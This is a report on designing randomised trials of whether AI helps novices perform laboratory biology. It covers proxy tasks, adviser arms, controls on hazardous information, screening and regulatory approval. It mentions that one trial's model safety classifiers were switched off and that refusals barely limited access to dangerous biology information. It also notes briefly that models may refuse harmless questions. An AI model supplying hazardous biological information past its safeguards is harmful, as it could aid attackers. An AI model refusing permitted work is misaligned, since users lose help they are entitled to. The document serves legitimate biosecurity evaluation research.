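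By this rule, pipetting is close to being too easy. Virus production and RNA measurement might be too hard, but the organiser could only find out by running a pilot with advisers. Cloning looks like the best of Active Site's tasks. Its 18% success rate leaves much room for improvement, it is harmless with the right DNA, and many of the failures came from design errors that a specialist could catch. The organiser could also plan the new trial using results from 153 novices, but would still need to include an internet-only arm.

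If a task is too easy, the Los Alamos researchers suggest making it harder with a shorter time limit, missing materials or mislabelled samples. Planted faults, such as the missing materials and mislabelled samples, would suit an adviser arm well because working out what went wrong is a large part of good teaching. The advisers must not know about the faults in advance.

Using a pilot to choose tasks can bias the result. An organiser who tries six tasks and keeps the one where advisers helped most will probably overestimate how much advisers help in general, which will make the AI look worse by comparison. To limit this, the organiser should set the cut-offs for choosing a task before the pilot, keep the pilot data out of the final analysis and report the rejected tasks. Even then, the findings will apply only to work that an adviser can teach in the time available.

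### From the proxy to the real threat

Success at a harmless task shows that a person has some of the skills a dangerous task would require. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that a successful participant could run a working laboratory or complete a whole project alone. Their participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the cloning was simpler than in real projects. Active Site adds that adeno-associated virus is generally easier to build than influenza.

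Participants also did not join the tasks together. They received ready-made plasmids for virus production, so a mistake in cloning could not spoil the next task, as it would in a real project. Olvera gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult whose members included doctors and microbiologists. The cult sprayed what it believed was anthrax from a rooftop but harmed nobody, because several separate things had gone wrong.

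Multiplying the success rates of individual tasks doesn't give the chance of completing a project that combines them. In the internet-only arm, multiplying the rates for the three core tasks gives about 1%, but 6.6% of participants completed all three. People who succeeded at one task were more likely to succeed at another, and participants could attempt virus production only after succeeding at cell culture. Advisers might strengthen or weaken the link between success on different tasks, depending on whether they mostly help the strongest or the weakest participants.

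It would be better to have participants use their own product from each stage in the next, with a harmless product throughout. Anyone who failed a stage could then receive a working sample and carry on. The trial would measure how many people completed the whole sequence without a replacement, and still collect results from everyone at every stage. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend independent stages so that everyone can be tested at every stage. In their own pilot, a failed day ended the attempt, so only four people reached day 3 on their first attempt.

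These omissions probably make the proxy easier than the real weapons task, so its success rates likely overestimate what an attacker could do. But trials may also underestimate it. METR points out that participants may be slow to learn how to use AI, and that other developers may need months to build tools that make a model more useful. It is still unknown whether trials like Active Site's overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect.

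An adviser arm also depends on the assumption that the AI and the adviser would compare in much the same way on the dangerous task as on the harmless one. This could easily be false. A specialist who has taught cloning for ten years has seen the common mistakes, but might have little to offer on a rare procedure beyond general good sense. The few people who know that procedure well might refuse to help.

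The AI could also do worse on a rare task. Liu and colleagues found that agents did well where they could draw on published knowledge and well-documented methods, and less well on a task that required new reasoning. The internet-only arm would have fewer videos and guides, too. The invented figures below show how much the measured uplift depends on which arm's performance falls more.

| Task | Internet-only | AI | Adviser | Share of the adviser's benefit that the AI provides |
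| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commonly taught proxy | 20% | 35% | 60% | 38% |
| Rare task on which advisers lose more | 5% | 15% | 20% | 67% |
| Rare task on which the AI loses more | 5% | 8% | 35% | 10% |

A trial could test whether its result holds for unfamiliar work by adding a second harmless task that few people teach. Advisers would have the right general training but no experience of the technique. If the AI provided a similar share of the adviser's benefit on both tasks, the comparison would be more believable for other unfamiliar work. A very different share would be a reason not to apply the result to weapons at all. The second task would add to the cost, but it would support the inference better than another version of cloning.

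### How far forecasters would change their minds

In the survey that Parry and colleagues describe, respondents also judged what the Active Site results meant for the risk of a disaster. They estimated the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

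Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%, a small change given how wrong many of them had been. The median forecaster had expected 27% of the AI arm to complete the core tasks, and 5.2% did.

The forecasters said they would respond more strongly to a large effect. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% succeeded in the laboratory with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate of outbreak risk would roughly double, to 0.7%.

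Most respondents also thought that success at the harmless tasks was strongly correlated with being able to construct an influenza virus. After seeing the results, they lowered their forecasts of whether novices could complete that longer project by more than their forecasts of an outbreak. They seem to have accepted the harmless tasks as a measure of laboratory skill while believing that an outbreak depends on many other things. This gives some support for using such tasks as proxies, but it is only opinion, and some of the respondents had misjudged how hard the tasks were.

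The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports an earlier survey in which the median expert estimated annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if LLMs reached certain capabilities. The two surveys differed in their questions and respondents, so the gap between 0.7% and 1.5% does not show that laboratory trials are less persuasive than other evidence.

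The Active Site trial had no adviser arm, so its results could not show how forecasters would react to one. An organiser could ask forecasters before a new trial begins. They would predict the success rate in each arm, then estimate the outbreak risk twice, first assuming the AI had proved as useful as an adviser and then assuming it had proved far less useful. If the two estimates were nearly the same, the organiser should ask whether the adviser arm was worth its cost.

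## Controlling hazardous information and screening people

Using a harmless task keeps most dangerous knowledge out of the trial arm with expert advisers. But participants can ask about anything, and an adviser may answer before noticing that the conversation has reached a dangerous topic. Dangerous knowledge can also spread from study materials to advisers, from transcripts to their later readers, and from publications to the public.

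Almost any laboratory advice could help somebody do harm, so advisers who avoided every possible risk could give almost no advice. The RAND working paper *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) uses a more practical standard, the "information hazard of concern", which is information that someone could misuse, with little or no modification, to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security on a broad scale. Advice on making a pathogen spread more easily would meet this standard, while advice on keeping cells free of contamination falls well short of it.

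### What an adviser might tell a participant

Unlike a web page, which is the same for every reader, an adviser can volunteer something the participant didn't ask about, combine facts that are harmless separately, and correct the mistake that was holding the participant back. These abilities are the reason for including an adviser arm, but they also mean that it needs tighter controls than an internet-only arm.

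Atanda and colleagues use the example of Ayman al-Zawahiri to show that publications can help an attacker. Al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, started an anthrax programme in 2001 after studying Western biomedical publications. Using only the open literature, the group built a rudimentary laboratory, but the large-scale attack it wanted never happened. An expert could have examined the group's work and explained what was wrong with it, which no journal article could do.

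The main control is a written scope that lists the topics advisers may discuss. It should not list forbidden topics, because such a list would itself be a guide to what is dangerous and would allow anything its writers forgot to include. For a cloning task, the scope might cover choosing among the supplied DNA fragments, understanding the equipment manuals, working out why a reaction failed and interpreting the sequencing results. Advisers could point out any problem that would stop the participant from completing the task, even one the participant had not noticed, but they would not volunteer other uses of the technique.

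Some questions will be hard to classify, so advisers also need a rule for referring these to a reviewer with biosecurity experience. The adviser tells the participant that the answer will take a few minutes, and the reviewer decides whether the adviser may answer fully, in part or not at all. The reviewer records the decision so that other advisers can follow it. The study plan should set a time limit for these decisions, because a participant who waits an hour loses a quarter of a four-hour session.

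The workload should be manageable. Participants in the AI arm of Hong and colleagues' trial sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but they would probably ask a human far fewer questions. With invented question and referral rates, if 50 participants each asked two questions in each of 39 sessions, advisers would receive 3,900 questions. If advisers referred 1% of these, the reviewer would get 39 cases, an average of one per session.

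A conversation might drift as follows. A participant is joining pieces of harmless DNA to make a plasmid that causes bacteria to glow. She asks why two of the pieces won't join, and the adviser tells her she has picked a wrong one. She then asks whether a different strain of bacteria would glow more brightly. The strain isn't in the inventory, so the adviser refers the question to the reviewer, who approves an answer because it is an ordinary laboratory strain. Finally, she asks whether the same approach would work for an influenza virus genome.

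The participant is probably just curious, but the answer has nothing to do with her task and could be hazardous. The adviser doesn't need to refer this question, because it is clearly out of scope. The adviser tells her that the study covers only the assigned plasmid, records the question and goes back to her experiment.

Advisers should refuse every out-of-scope question with the same neutral sentence, including harmless questions about careers or the news, so that a refusal doesn't reveal which topics are dangerous. Saying "It would work, but I can't tell you how" confirms the participant's idea, and a long explanation of the danger could teach the participant more than a short answer would.

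These rules only work if study staff can monitor the conversations. Text chat on a platform run by the study is the easiest to monitor. Video calls need a recording or an observer, and help at the bench needs an observer in the room. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend directly observing participants throughout, with a clear standard for when observers should intervene. Observers in an adviser arm would need a similar standard for interrupting the adviser.

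Participants might also contact advisers privately. Hong and colleagues gave each participant a pseudonym for study activities, mainly to keep staff from knowing who was in which arm. Private contact would be harder if advisers knew participants only by pseudonyms and participants didn't know advisers' full names. Software can also record which programs and websites people use on study devices, as it did in the Active Site trial.

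Monitoring will not catch everything. In an exit survey, four of the 76 people in Active Site's internet-only arm said they had occasionally used AI for help with the study. Some practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggest a post-trial amnesty in which participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. Researchers running an adviser arm could offer advisers the same amnesty and ask both advisers and participants about private contact.

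### What the study might tell an adviser

Advisers need to know the participants' goal, the available materials and the rules for giving help, but not how the task relates to a weapon. The most sensitive document in the study may be the one that matches each skill a dangerous activity requires with a harmless equivalent. Even if written in general terms, it shows what the organisers believe an attacker would find difficult.

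Advisers should know that the trial concerns AI and biosecurity, since they are lending their expertise to it, but the organiser can explain the purpose without sharing the detailed threat model. Advisers should not have access to the AI arm's conversations, particularly if the AI's safeguards are switched off. The conversations could contain hazardous information, and reading the AI's answers could change the advice that advisers give.

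The simplest arrangement is to keep separate folders for the threat model, the advisers' instructions, the AI transcripts and the participants' identities, and to give each person only the folders they need. Trials already separate access to prevent bias, and the same practice can protect hazardous information with little extra effort. At Active Site, for example, only two coordinators knew which arm participants were in, and they collected the samples but did not assess them.

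### Who can read the transcripts

A transcript is easier to misuse than the conversation it records, because people can copy it, search it and compare it with hundreds of others. Transcripts from an adviser arm would contain novices' mistakes alongside experts' corrections, much like a troubleshooting manual. If the task is harmless, most of this material would be too. Passages in which a conversation went beyond the permitted scope are the ones that need protection.

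People who were not involved in the trial may also read its records. MATS, a fellowship programme for AI safety researchers, invites applicants to work on Active Site's data. In MATS's *Active Site*, which describes this opportunity, the mentor expects to have chat logs, weekly laboratory notebook entries and surveys from a new trial of novices in 2026. Applicants must be able to recognise and properly handle potentially hazardous information. This requirement is sensible, but it relies on each new reader's judgement.

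Deleting all the transcripts as soon as the trial ends would be safer, but researchers could no longer use them to study the results. SecureBio and RAND needed the saved conversations and notebooks to find out why so many of Active Site's participants had failed at cloning. An adviser arm would need the same kind of analysis.

Paskov and colleagues' handling of their own interviews is a useful model. They restricted the raw recordings and the transcripts that identified people to authorised project staff, kept them in encrypted storage, and deleted the recordings after transcribing and anonymising them. Their aim was to protect the interviewees, but a similar routine would suit an adviser arm:

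- Store transcripts under pseudonyms, apart from the file that links pseudonyms to names.
- Have the reviewer remove out-of-scope passages before analysts see the transcripts, leaving a note of the type of question and how the adviser responded.
- Set a deletion date for the full transcripts, such as a year after publication, and keep only the coded data after that.
- Forbid anyone to use the transcripts to train an AI model without a separate review.

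The last rule is important because experts' corrections of novices would make attractive training data, and a model trained on them could give any user the same advice.

### What to publish

Checking for hazards just before publication is too late, because the advisers will already have given participants their advice. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit, wants checks to begin at the proposal stage. NTI (2026) advises funders to look for risks from accidents, deliberate misuse and hazardous information, and to pay for safety and security measures in the projects they support. An organiser can therefore reasonably include the cost of a hazard reviewer's time in a grant application.

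Atanda and colleagues describe checks that cover the whole project. The lead researcher answers ten questions when submitting the proposal, typically in less than half an hour. The researcher answers another 16 within eight weeks of the start and no later than the project's midpoint, then answers both sets again before publication. Leaders of the organisation can pause or stop the work at any stage. They can consult an independent group of experts on difficult cases, but the organisation makes the final decision.

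For an adviser arm, the midpoint is rather late for the longer questionnaire. At the rate assumed above, advisers in an eight-week trial might have answered about 2,000 questions by then. It would be better to complete the questionnaire after the pilot and review the answers at the end of the first week.

The researchers score the likelihood of misuse and its consequences from 1 to 5, and the combination points to one of four outcomes:

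1. Do the research and publish it normally.
2. Do it, but leave hazardous methods or data out of the publication.
3. Do it, but share the results only with selected people who need them.
4. Do not do it.

For example, a likelihood of 3 and a consequence of 2 lead to the second outcome. Atanda and colleagues warn that such scores are crude, because the lowest likelihood category can contain both a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance, although the expected harm from the second is 100 times as great. They recommend especially careful judgement about very unlikely but catastrophic events. They designed the system for information and expect laboratories to adapt it.

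Researchers can safely publish most of what readers need to know about an adviser arm, including the advisers' qualifications, when they were available, how many questions they answered and declined, and the success rates. The results would be hard to use without these details. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that AI companies often don't report whether participants had a day or a week for a task.

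For details that really are sensitive, interviewees also proposed having an advisory board with scientific and security expertise review what to release, and publishing different amounts of detail for different audiences. Hong and colleagues' advisory board, which included experts in biosecurity, virology and national security, had to authorise publication. Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on the board. Funders may have useful expertise, but most of the people who decide on publication should have no stake in the result.

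*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) recommends making withheld details more credible by giving them to an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute, and publishing that party's statement with the results. The standard is mainly for tests of AI models without human participants, but the idea works equally well for an adviser arm. The third party could read a sample of transcripts and confirm that advisers had stayed within their scope.

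Restricted sharing is only a partial solution. One of the experts Atanda and colleagues consulted pointed out that information is very difficult to control once someone else has it, even a government. If a transcript is too dangerous for most readers, the organiser should ask whether the study needs to keep it.

### When the AI may answer but the adviser may not

The controls on advisers can bias the comparison with AI. If an adviser must decline a question that the tested model answers, the two arms differ in what participants are allowed to learn as well as in the quality of their help. The AI may then look better simply because it has fewer restrictions.

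Participants could realistically get hazardous information from the models. Active Site switched off its models' safety classifiers, and even ordinary safeguards may make little difference. Scale AI reports that in its trial with SecureBio, refusals did not appear to meaningfully limit novices' access to most of the relevant information, although many of the questions concerned dangerous biology.

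To see how large the bias could be, take the invented success rates given earlier for a commonly taught task: 20% with the internet alone, 35% with AI and 60% with an adviser who can answer everything. The AI provides 15/40, or 38%, of the adviser's benefit. Now suppose a quarter of the people with advisers need an answer that the scope forbids, and only 20% of them succeed without it. The adviser arm's success rate falls to 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%, and the AI's share rises to 15/30, or 50%, even though its advice is no better.

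The bias can also go the other way if the model refuses harmless questions that an adviser would answer. It can change during the trial, too. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees noticed that a model began refusing far more often after an update. If that happened halfway through a trial, people in the AI arm would lose some of their help, but those with advisers would not.

One remedy is to apply the same scope to both arms. The organiser could instruct the model to discuss only the permitted topics, then give the model and the advisers the same borderline questions and compare their decisions. The AI company would also have to keep the model and its filters unchanged throughout the trial. This would make the comparison fairer, but the result would apply only to a restricted model, so it would be of limited use to a company that wanted to know what people could do with the unrestricted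 one.

A better remedy is to choose a proxy task that participants can complete without asking the forbidden question. Active Site's tasks used unrelated biological materials, so an adviser would not have had to conceal the next step towards a dangerous product. The pilot can test whether a new task is equally suitable. If advisers have to decline questions that participants need answered, the organiser should change the task. Declining questions asked out of curiosity, like the one about influenza, matters much less because participants can still finish.

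Whichever remedy they choose, organisers should record for both arms how many participants had a question declined, whether the task required the answer, and how long any referral took. They should keep these participants in the analysis, because people who ask difficult questions may be further ahead than the rest, and leaving them out would make the arms less comparable.

Counting refusals can show how large the bias might be, although it cannot correct it. Suppose 25 of 50 people with advisers succeed, and advisers declined to answer a necessary question from four of those who failed. If all four would otherwise have succeeded, the adviser arm's success rate would have been 58% instead of 50%. If the AI arm's rate was 35%, refusals alone cannot explain why it did worse than the adviser arm, but they add to the uncertainty about the size of the gap, which could be 15 percentage points or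 as many as 23.

### Checking advisers and participants

Screening protects a trial's results as well as the public. An experienced biologist posing as a novice would distort the results even if he meant no harm, and so would an adviser who wanted one company's model to fail.

The organiser should check advisers' identity documents, confirm their current employment directly with the employer and contact their references. Recruitment includes checking professional qualifications, but security screening should also cover affiliations. Advisers should declare any job, consultancy, research funding or shares connected with the companies whose models are in the trial, or with their competitors. They should also say whether they know any participants, because a trial that recruits at local universities could easily pair an adviser with one of their own students.

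A financial connection need not exclude someone, but readers should know about it. For instance, Romero-Severson and colleagues disclose that OpenAI gave them access to the ChatGPT models they studied.

Participants need fewer checks if the task is harmless. The organiser should confirm their identity and age, ask about connections to advisers and AI companies, and verify their lack of experience as far as possible. Zhang and colleagues classified 57 people as biology novices from their self-reported backgrounds. A university transcript or an employment history would provide some independent evidence.

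Formal government vetting mostly depends on the material, information or site a person will have access to, so a trial with harmless materials in an ordinary laboratory would not normally require it.

| Check | What it involves | When it applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US security risk assessment | The FBI looks for legal grounds for exclusion, such as certain criminal convictions | Before a person gets access to "select agents", the dangerous pathogens and toxins on a federal list |
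| US security clearance | Investigators examine matters such as criminal record, finances and foreign contacts | Access to classified information, with a government sponsor |
| UK Baseline Personnel Security Standard | The employer checks identity, right to work, employment history and unspent criminal convictions | Government staff and many contractors |
| UK national security vetting | Government vetting officers carry out checks at several levels of depth | Sensitive posts, sites or information, with an approved sponsor |
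| UK controls on dangerous pathogens | Police can ask who has access, and the Home Secretary can bar a person | Laboratories that hold pathogens or toxins on a statutory list |

An organiser usually can't get a security clearance for an adviser just as an extra precaution, because clearances require a sponsor and an official need. The UK's baseline screening standard is easier to copy because it consists of ordinary employment checks. The laboratory's security office should confirm the current rules, and the organiser should consider the trial's legal duties separately.

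No check can reveal what a person will decide to do later. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist with authorised access to anthrax at a US Army laboratory, posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before any trial, and a National Research Council committee later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores had come from. Still, if the FBI was right, limiting access to authorised staff did not prevent the attack.

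Screening is also inefficient when malicious people are rare. Suppose one applicant in 10,000 intends harm, and a background check flags half of those people and 2% of everyone else (invented figures). Among 1,000 applicants, it would flag about 20 innocent people and probably no malicious ones. The chance that a person who passed intends harm would be about 1 in 20,000, down from 1 in 10,000 before the check.

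The controls on conversations and documents must therefore work even if screening has missed someone. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, insiders pose a distinct risk because they can bypass verification, authorisation and monitoring. Advisers are insiders in this sense, so they should not be able to edit their own transcripts or approve their own referrals, and someone else should regularly check a sample of their conversations.

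### Vetted staff or open recruitment

Los Alamos recruited its ten participants from its own employees. This is quick because the employer already knows who they are and where they have worked. It can also discipline anyone who breaks the rules. The laboratory designs nuclear weapons and many of its staff hold clearances, but Romero-Severson and colleagues don't mention whether these ten did, and employment there doesn't by itself show that someone has passed a particular level of vetting.

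Active Site recruited openly in the Boston area through universities, social media, recruitment platforms and community events. Participants had to be adults with enough English to follow the instructions, little laboratory experience and time to attend. The listed criteria did not include a background check. That seems proportionate for harmless, supervised tasks, and it helped the team enrol 153 people, close to its target of 160.

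Requiring a security clearance would have made recruiting participants much harder. Clearances can take months, US ones are generally open only to citizens, and many students available for one summer would have found other work before their clearance arrived. A trial could avoid the delay by using people who are already cleared, but few institutions could find 150 suitable novices among their staff.

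Vetted employees may also be less like the people whose abilities the trial is meant to estimate. They have worked at a research institution and are used to following procedures. Even those without laboratory experience may know how to question a specialist, which could increase the benefit of having an adviser. Open recruitment has its own bias, since 81% of Active Site's participants were undergraduates and half studied biological sciences. Romero-Severson and colleagues think a representative group is probably impossible to recruit, and recommend recording participants' individual characteristics instead.

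Random assignment keeps the arms comparable with either source of participants, but the effects may differ in size for other people. For most trials, the best arrangement is therefore to recruit participants openly, with basic checks, and to screen the much smaller number of advisers more thoroughly. A university teacher who has passed ordinary employment checks and has never worked with dangerous pathogens would usually be a better adviser than a cleared biodefence specialist, who may know far more that they would have to withhold.

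## Getting ethics, biosafety and legal approval

After choosing a harmless task and writing down the advisers' scope, the organiser needs approval before starting. An ethics board protects the people in the trial, and a biosafety committee examines the organisms and the laboratory. A dual-use review assesses whether the research could help someone do harm. A lawyer checks whether the advisers' help could break export or weapons law. The pilot needs approval too, because its volunteers are also research participants. METR lists ethics approval, task piloting and recruitment among the time-consuming parts of setting up the Active Site trial.

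These are the main rules as of October 2026. The host institution's safety and legal offices should confirm how they apply.

| Review | United States | United Kingdom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human-subjects ethics | Federal rule 45 CFR 46, for research with federal involvement | University and funder policies; data-protection law |
| Biosafety | National Institutes of Health (NIH) guidelines on recombinant and synthetic DNA | Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014 |
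| Dual-use research | Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research, July 2026 | No single equivalent; funder and university policies |
| Technical assistance | Export and arms-traffic regulations; criminal law on weapons | Export Control Order 2008; criminal law on weapons |

### The ethics board

American ethics boards are called institutional review boards (IRBs). The federal rule they apply, published in eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, covers research that a federal department conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. According to the Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), the government did not extend the rule to clinical trials without federal funding. Federal rules may therefore not require a privately funded uplift trial to seek approval, but its host institution or state may.

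The organiser should get approval anyway. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that formal review is an important step in making this kind of research legitimate, and their laboratory's own review board approved their pilot before anyone enrolled. An organisation without its own board can hire a commercial one. Active Site used Advarra, which approved the study plan and every amendment.

The ethics board checks that risks to participants are low and reasonable, selection is fair, people give informed consent, and their data stay confidential. The physical risks are modest if the task is harmless. An adviser arm mostly raises questions about whether the advisers are themselves research subjects, who may read their conversations with participants, and whether it is fair to give some participants much more help than others.

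Some low-risk research is exempt from most of the federal rule, but an adviser arm may not qualify. One exemption covers comparisons of teaching methods, but only in established educational settings, and a laboratory set up for a trial probably isn't one. Another covers harmless interventions that are "brief in duration", which might include an afternoon of designing DNA on a computer but not eight weeks in a laboratory.

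Even the afternoon session might need some ethics review. If the records identify people and their disclosure could damage someone's reputation or job prospects, the exemption applies only after a limited review by the ethics board. For example, a transcript in which a specialist gives worse advice than a chatbot could damage the specialist's reputation.

Researchers also need the board's approval before they change the study, unless the change is needed to remove an immediate danger to a participant. Changes may be needed soon after a study starts. Active Site, for example, lowered its pipetting standard on the second day. In an adviser arm, a reviewer who lets advisers discuss a new topic could be changing the study without approval. The application should describe the referral procedure in enough detail for the original approval to cover routine decisions. One experienced board member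 can approve minor changes, which is faster than waiting for a full meeting.

The board can reject the study or demand changes. It can also suspend the work later if the researchers break its conditions or someone suffers unexpected serious harm. The institution's leaders can block a study the board has approved but cannot approve one it has rejected.

In the UK, no single law requires ethics review for a trial like this, but universities and most research funders do. Data-protection law applies to recordings of identifiable people whether or not a committee has approved the study.

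### The biosafety committee

An institutional biosafety committee decides whether the laboratory can safely handle the organisms and genetic material in the study. In the US, the NIH guidelines require such a committee at institutions that receive NIH money for research with recombinant or synthetic DNA. Active Site had private funders but still set up a committee, and Hong and colleagues thank two of its members in their paper.

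The committee will want to know each organism's risk group, the containment level and the training participants receive. Active Site's laboratory operated at biosafety level 2, the second of four levels. Its human cells were in Risk Group 2, and its bacteria and virus were in Risk Group 1, the lowest. Participants took safety training online and in person, and anyone who couldn't complete it was ineligible.

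Novices in any arm may try an unsafe method they found online. An adviser usually makes this less likely, but a novice may follow unsafe advice because it comes from a specialist who says, "We always do that on the open bench in my lab." The application should list the permitted materials and procedures and state that local safety rules override any advice. Advisers, including remote ones, should take the participants' safety training so that they know those rules. Safety staff must be able to stop work in any arm, whoever suggested it.

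The committee can refuse the study if the laboratory or the training is inadequate. Adding an organism or a new kind of genetic modification during the trial would need fresh approval.

In Great Britain, the laboratory must assess the risks of work with genetically modified organisms and get advice on the assessment from a safety committee. It must also notify the Health and Safety Executive before first using its premises for such work. Riskier work requires further notification.

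### Dual-use review and what it leaves out

Dual-use research is legitimate research whose methods or results someone could use to do harm. On 20 July 2026, a US government policy replaced the 2024 policy on dual-use research and potential pandemic pathogens. According to Mondaq's legal briefing *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, the old policy relied mainly on lists, whereas the new one can apply to any biological agent. The new policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which seeks, or has a substantial risk of producing, certain dangerous changes in an agent that could seriously harm society.

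A trial with harmless cells and plasmids should fall well outside the ban but may still involve paperwork. Institutions with federal life sciences funding must check all their proposed and ongoing life sciences research against the new criteria, and must monitor some research funded by other sources. An institution that breaks the rules could lose grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years. Even a privately funded organiser who uses a university laboratory should therefore ask the university for a written decision.

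Federal agencies have until 17 November 2026, 120 days from 20 July, to issue guidance, so anyone who applies before then may have to revise the application. The policy's wording may also cause difficulties. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who support tighter regulation fear the policy is too vague.

The policy's restrictions on international research could also affect the adviser arm. They prohibit certain work with designated countries, institutions or individuals, and require a risk assessment for other foreign research. A specialist who answers questions by video from abroad might count as a foreign collaborator. The simplest solution is to recruit advisers who live and work in the country where the trial takes place.

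The policy restricts advice much less. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson interprets it as allowing work that remains purely computational unless a foreign "entity of concern" takes part. He also notes that it prohibits recreating the 1918 influenza virus. On his reading, a study like Reflection AI's, which only asked participants to write a plan for recreating the virus, would apparently fall outside the policy.

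The ethics board (IRB) can't fill this gap. Under section 46.111 of the federal rule, it weighs the risks to subjects against any benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge the research may produce. But it should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy.

This restriction makes sense for most research. Without it, a board could block a sound study of policing because its members disliked what politicians might do with the findings. In a biosecurity trial, though, it means the board can count the value of learning how much AI helps novices, but not the harm that might follow if someone used the findings to plan an attack. The board may invite a biosecurity expert as a non-voting adviser, but this doesn't change what the board is allowed to weigh.

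A US trial could therefore get every required approval without anyone judging whether its transcripts or results would help an attacker. The same could happen in the UK, where misuse review depends largely on the funder and the university. The organiser needs a separate body to assess this risk.

### Active Site's advisory board

Active Site gave this job to its ten-member advisory board and needed the board's approval before publishing. Two funders were represented on the board: Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum's members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which developed the tested models.

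Hong and colleagues report that funders had no authority over the design or running of the trial, but two of them had a say, through the board, in whether the results were published. Employees of the three AI companies also helped with design and operations. Nothing in the paper suggests that anyone interfered with the findings, and the team had registered its main outcome in advance. Still, a result showing little uplift was convenient for the companies, so a sceptic could reasonably want them to be less involved in the decision to publish.

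Disclosure helps readers judge this for themselves. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, recommend reporting who had authority over design, analysis and publication, and any support from companies whose products are being evaluated, including free access to models. Their 33 guidelines are a proposal, and nobody has yet tested whether following them improves studies.

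An adviser arm should have a board like Active Site's, but with the power to approve the advisers' scope before the pilot and to pause the trial. Funders' representatives could attend without voting. The board's written terms should let it delay or remove hazardous details, but not suppress a result because someone dislikes it. An AI company might dislike the finding that its model is as helpful as an experienced teacher, and a group campaigning for tighter AI rules the opposite finding. For a small trial, three or four board members could be enough, rather than ten, if they include a biosecurity specialist and someone who has taught novices in a laboratory.

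### Export controls and weapons law

Export controls apply to knowledge as well as goods. Under US law, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national in the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. An adviser could therefore make an export by giving tailored technical help to a participant who is a foreign student. Advice on standard cloning and cell culture will rarely cause a problem, because the controls generally exclude published information and ordinary university teaching.

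US controls also exclude much basic research that scientists intend to publish. But researchers can lose this exclusion if they accept limits on publication for commercial or national-security reasons, and giving an advisory board the power to block publication might count as such a limit. A lawyer should read the board's terms before anyone signs them. If advisers need to explain only published methods, the trial won't have to rely on this exclusion.

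In the US, it is a crime to teach someone to make a biological weapon knowing that they intend to use it for a violent federal crime. Export rules also bar Americans from knowingly supporting a biological weapons programme, even by sharing information that is not otherwise controlled. In the UK, the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to give instruction in making or using biological weapons, though people have a defence if their purpose had nothing to do with terrorism. UK export controls can cover advice sent abroad by email, telephone or video, and are stricter when the adviser knows the advice may contribute to weapons of mass destruction.

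An adviser who helps a student make bacteria glow is not breaking these laws. But if the student revealed a violent plan, any further help could break them. Advisers should be free to end a conversation immediately and should know whom to call. The participants' consent form should explain that confidentiality does not cover threats of violence.

If the task requires controlled technology and the organiser can't get a licence, the trial can't go ahead in that form. Changing the task is usually easier than seeking a licence.

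### The adviser as worker and research subject

Advisers work for the trial, but they are probably also research subjects. The US rule defines a human subject as a living person "about whom" a researcher obtains and analyses information by interacting with them. Researchers collect information about an adviser if they record the adviser's answers, compare them with an AI's and estimate how much participants' results depend on which adviser they had. They collect no such information about a technician who prepares samples, so the technician is not a subject.

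The organiser should describe the adviser's role to the ethics board and ask for a written decision on whether advisers are also research subjects. It is reasonable to treat the adviser as only part of the treatment, like a drug in a medical trial, in a study like the Los Alamos pilot, where a specialist helped people who were stuck but the researchers did not measure how good the help was. That position is much harder to defend when researchers score the advisers' answers. Paying advisers doesn't settle the question, since the trial also pays its participants.

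The safest approach is to have advisers sign both a work contract and a research consent form. The contract covers hours, pay, confidentiality and insurance, and confirms that any other employer has agreed to the work. The consent form should explain:

- what the study records, how long it keeps the recordings and who can see them
- that researchers will compare the adviser's answers with those of an AI and of other advisers
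- whether participants will rate the adviser
- whether publications may quote the adviser's messages
- which uses of the data are optional, and how long the adviser has to withdraw permission for them.

Recording advisers' conversations with participants can't be optional, because staff need the recordings to monitor for hazards. Candidates should know this before they accept the job. The consent form should also explain what happens if an adviser leaves. The study will usually need to keep that adviser's conversations, since they also contain participants' data.

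The main risk to advisers is to their reputations. Suppose five equally good advisers each help ten people, and each participant has a 50% chance of succeeding. A particular adviser has a 17% chance of seeing three or fewer successes, and there is a 61% chance that this happens to at least one of the five. A table of success rates by adviser would therefore probably make at least one good adviser look bad.

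Publications should report how much results varied between advisers without giving each one's success rate. They should also describe qualifications for the group as a whole, such as "PhDs and three to fifteen years of teaching experience". If the paper listed qualifications individually, colleagues could recognise the only plant virologist among five advisers. Advisers who want public credit could be named in the acknowledgements, with nothing to link them to their results.

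### Participants with unequal help

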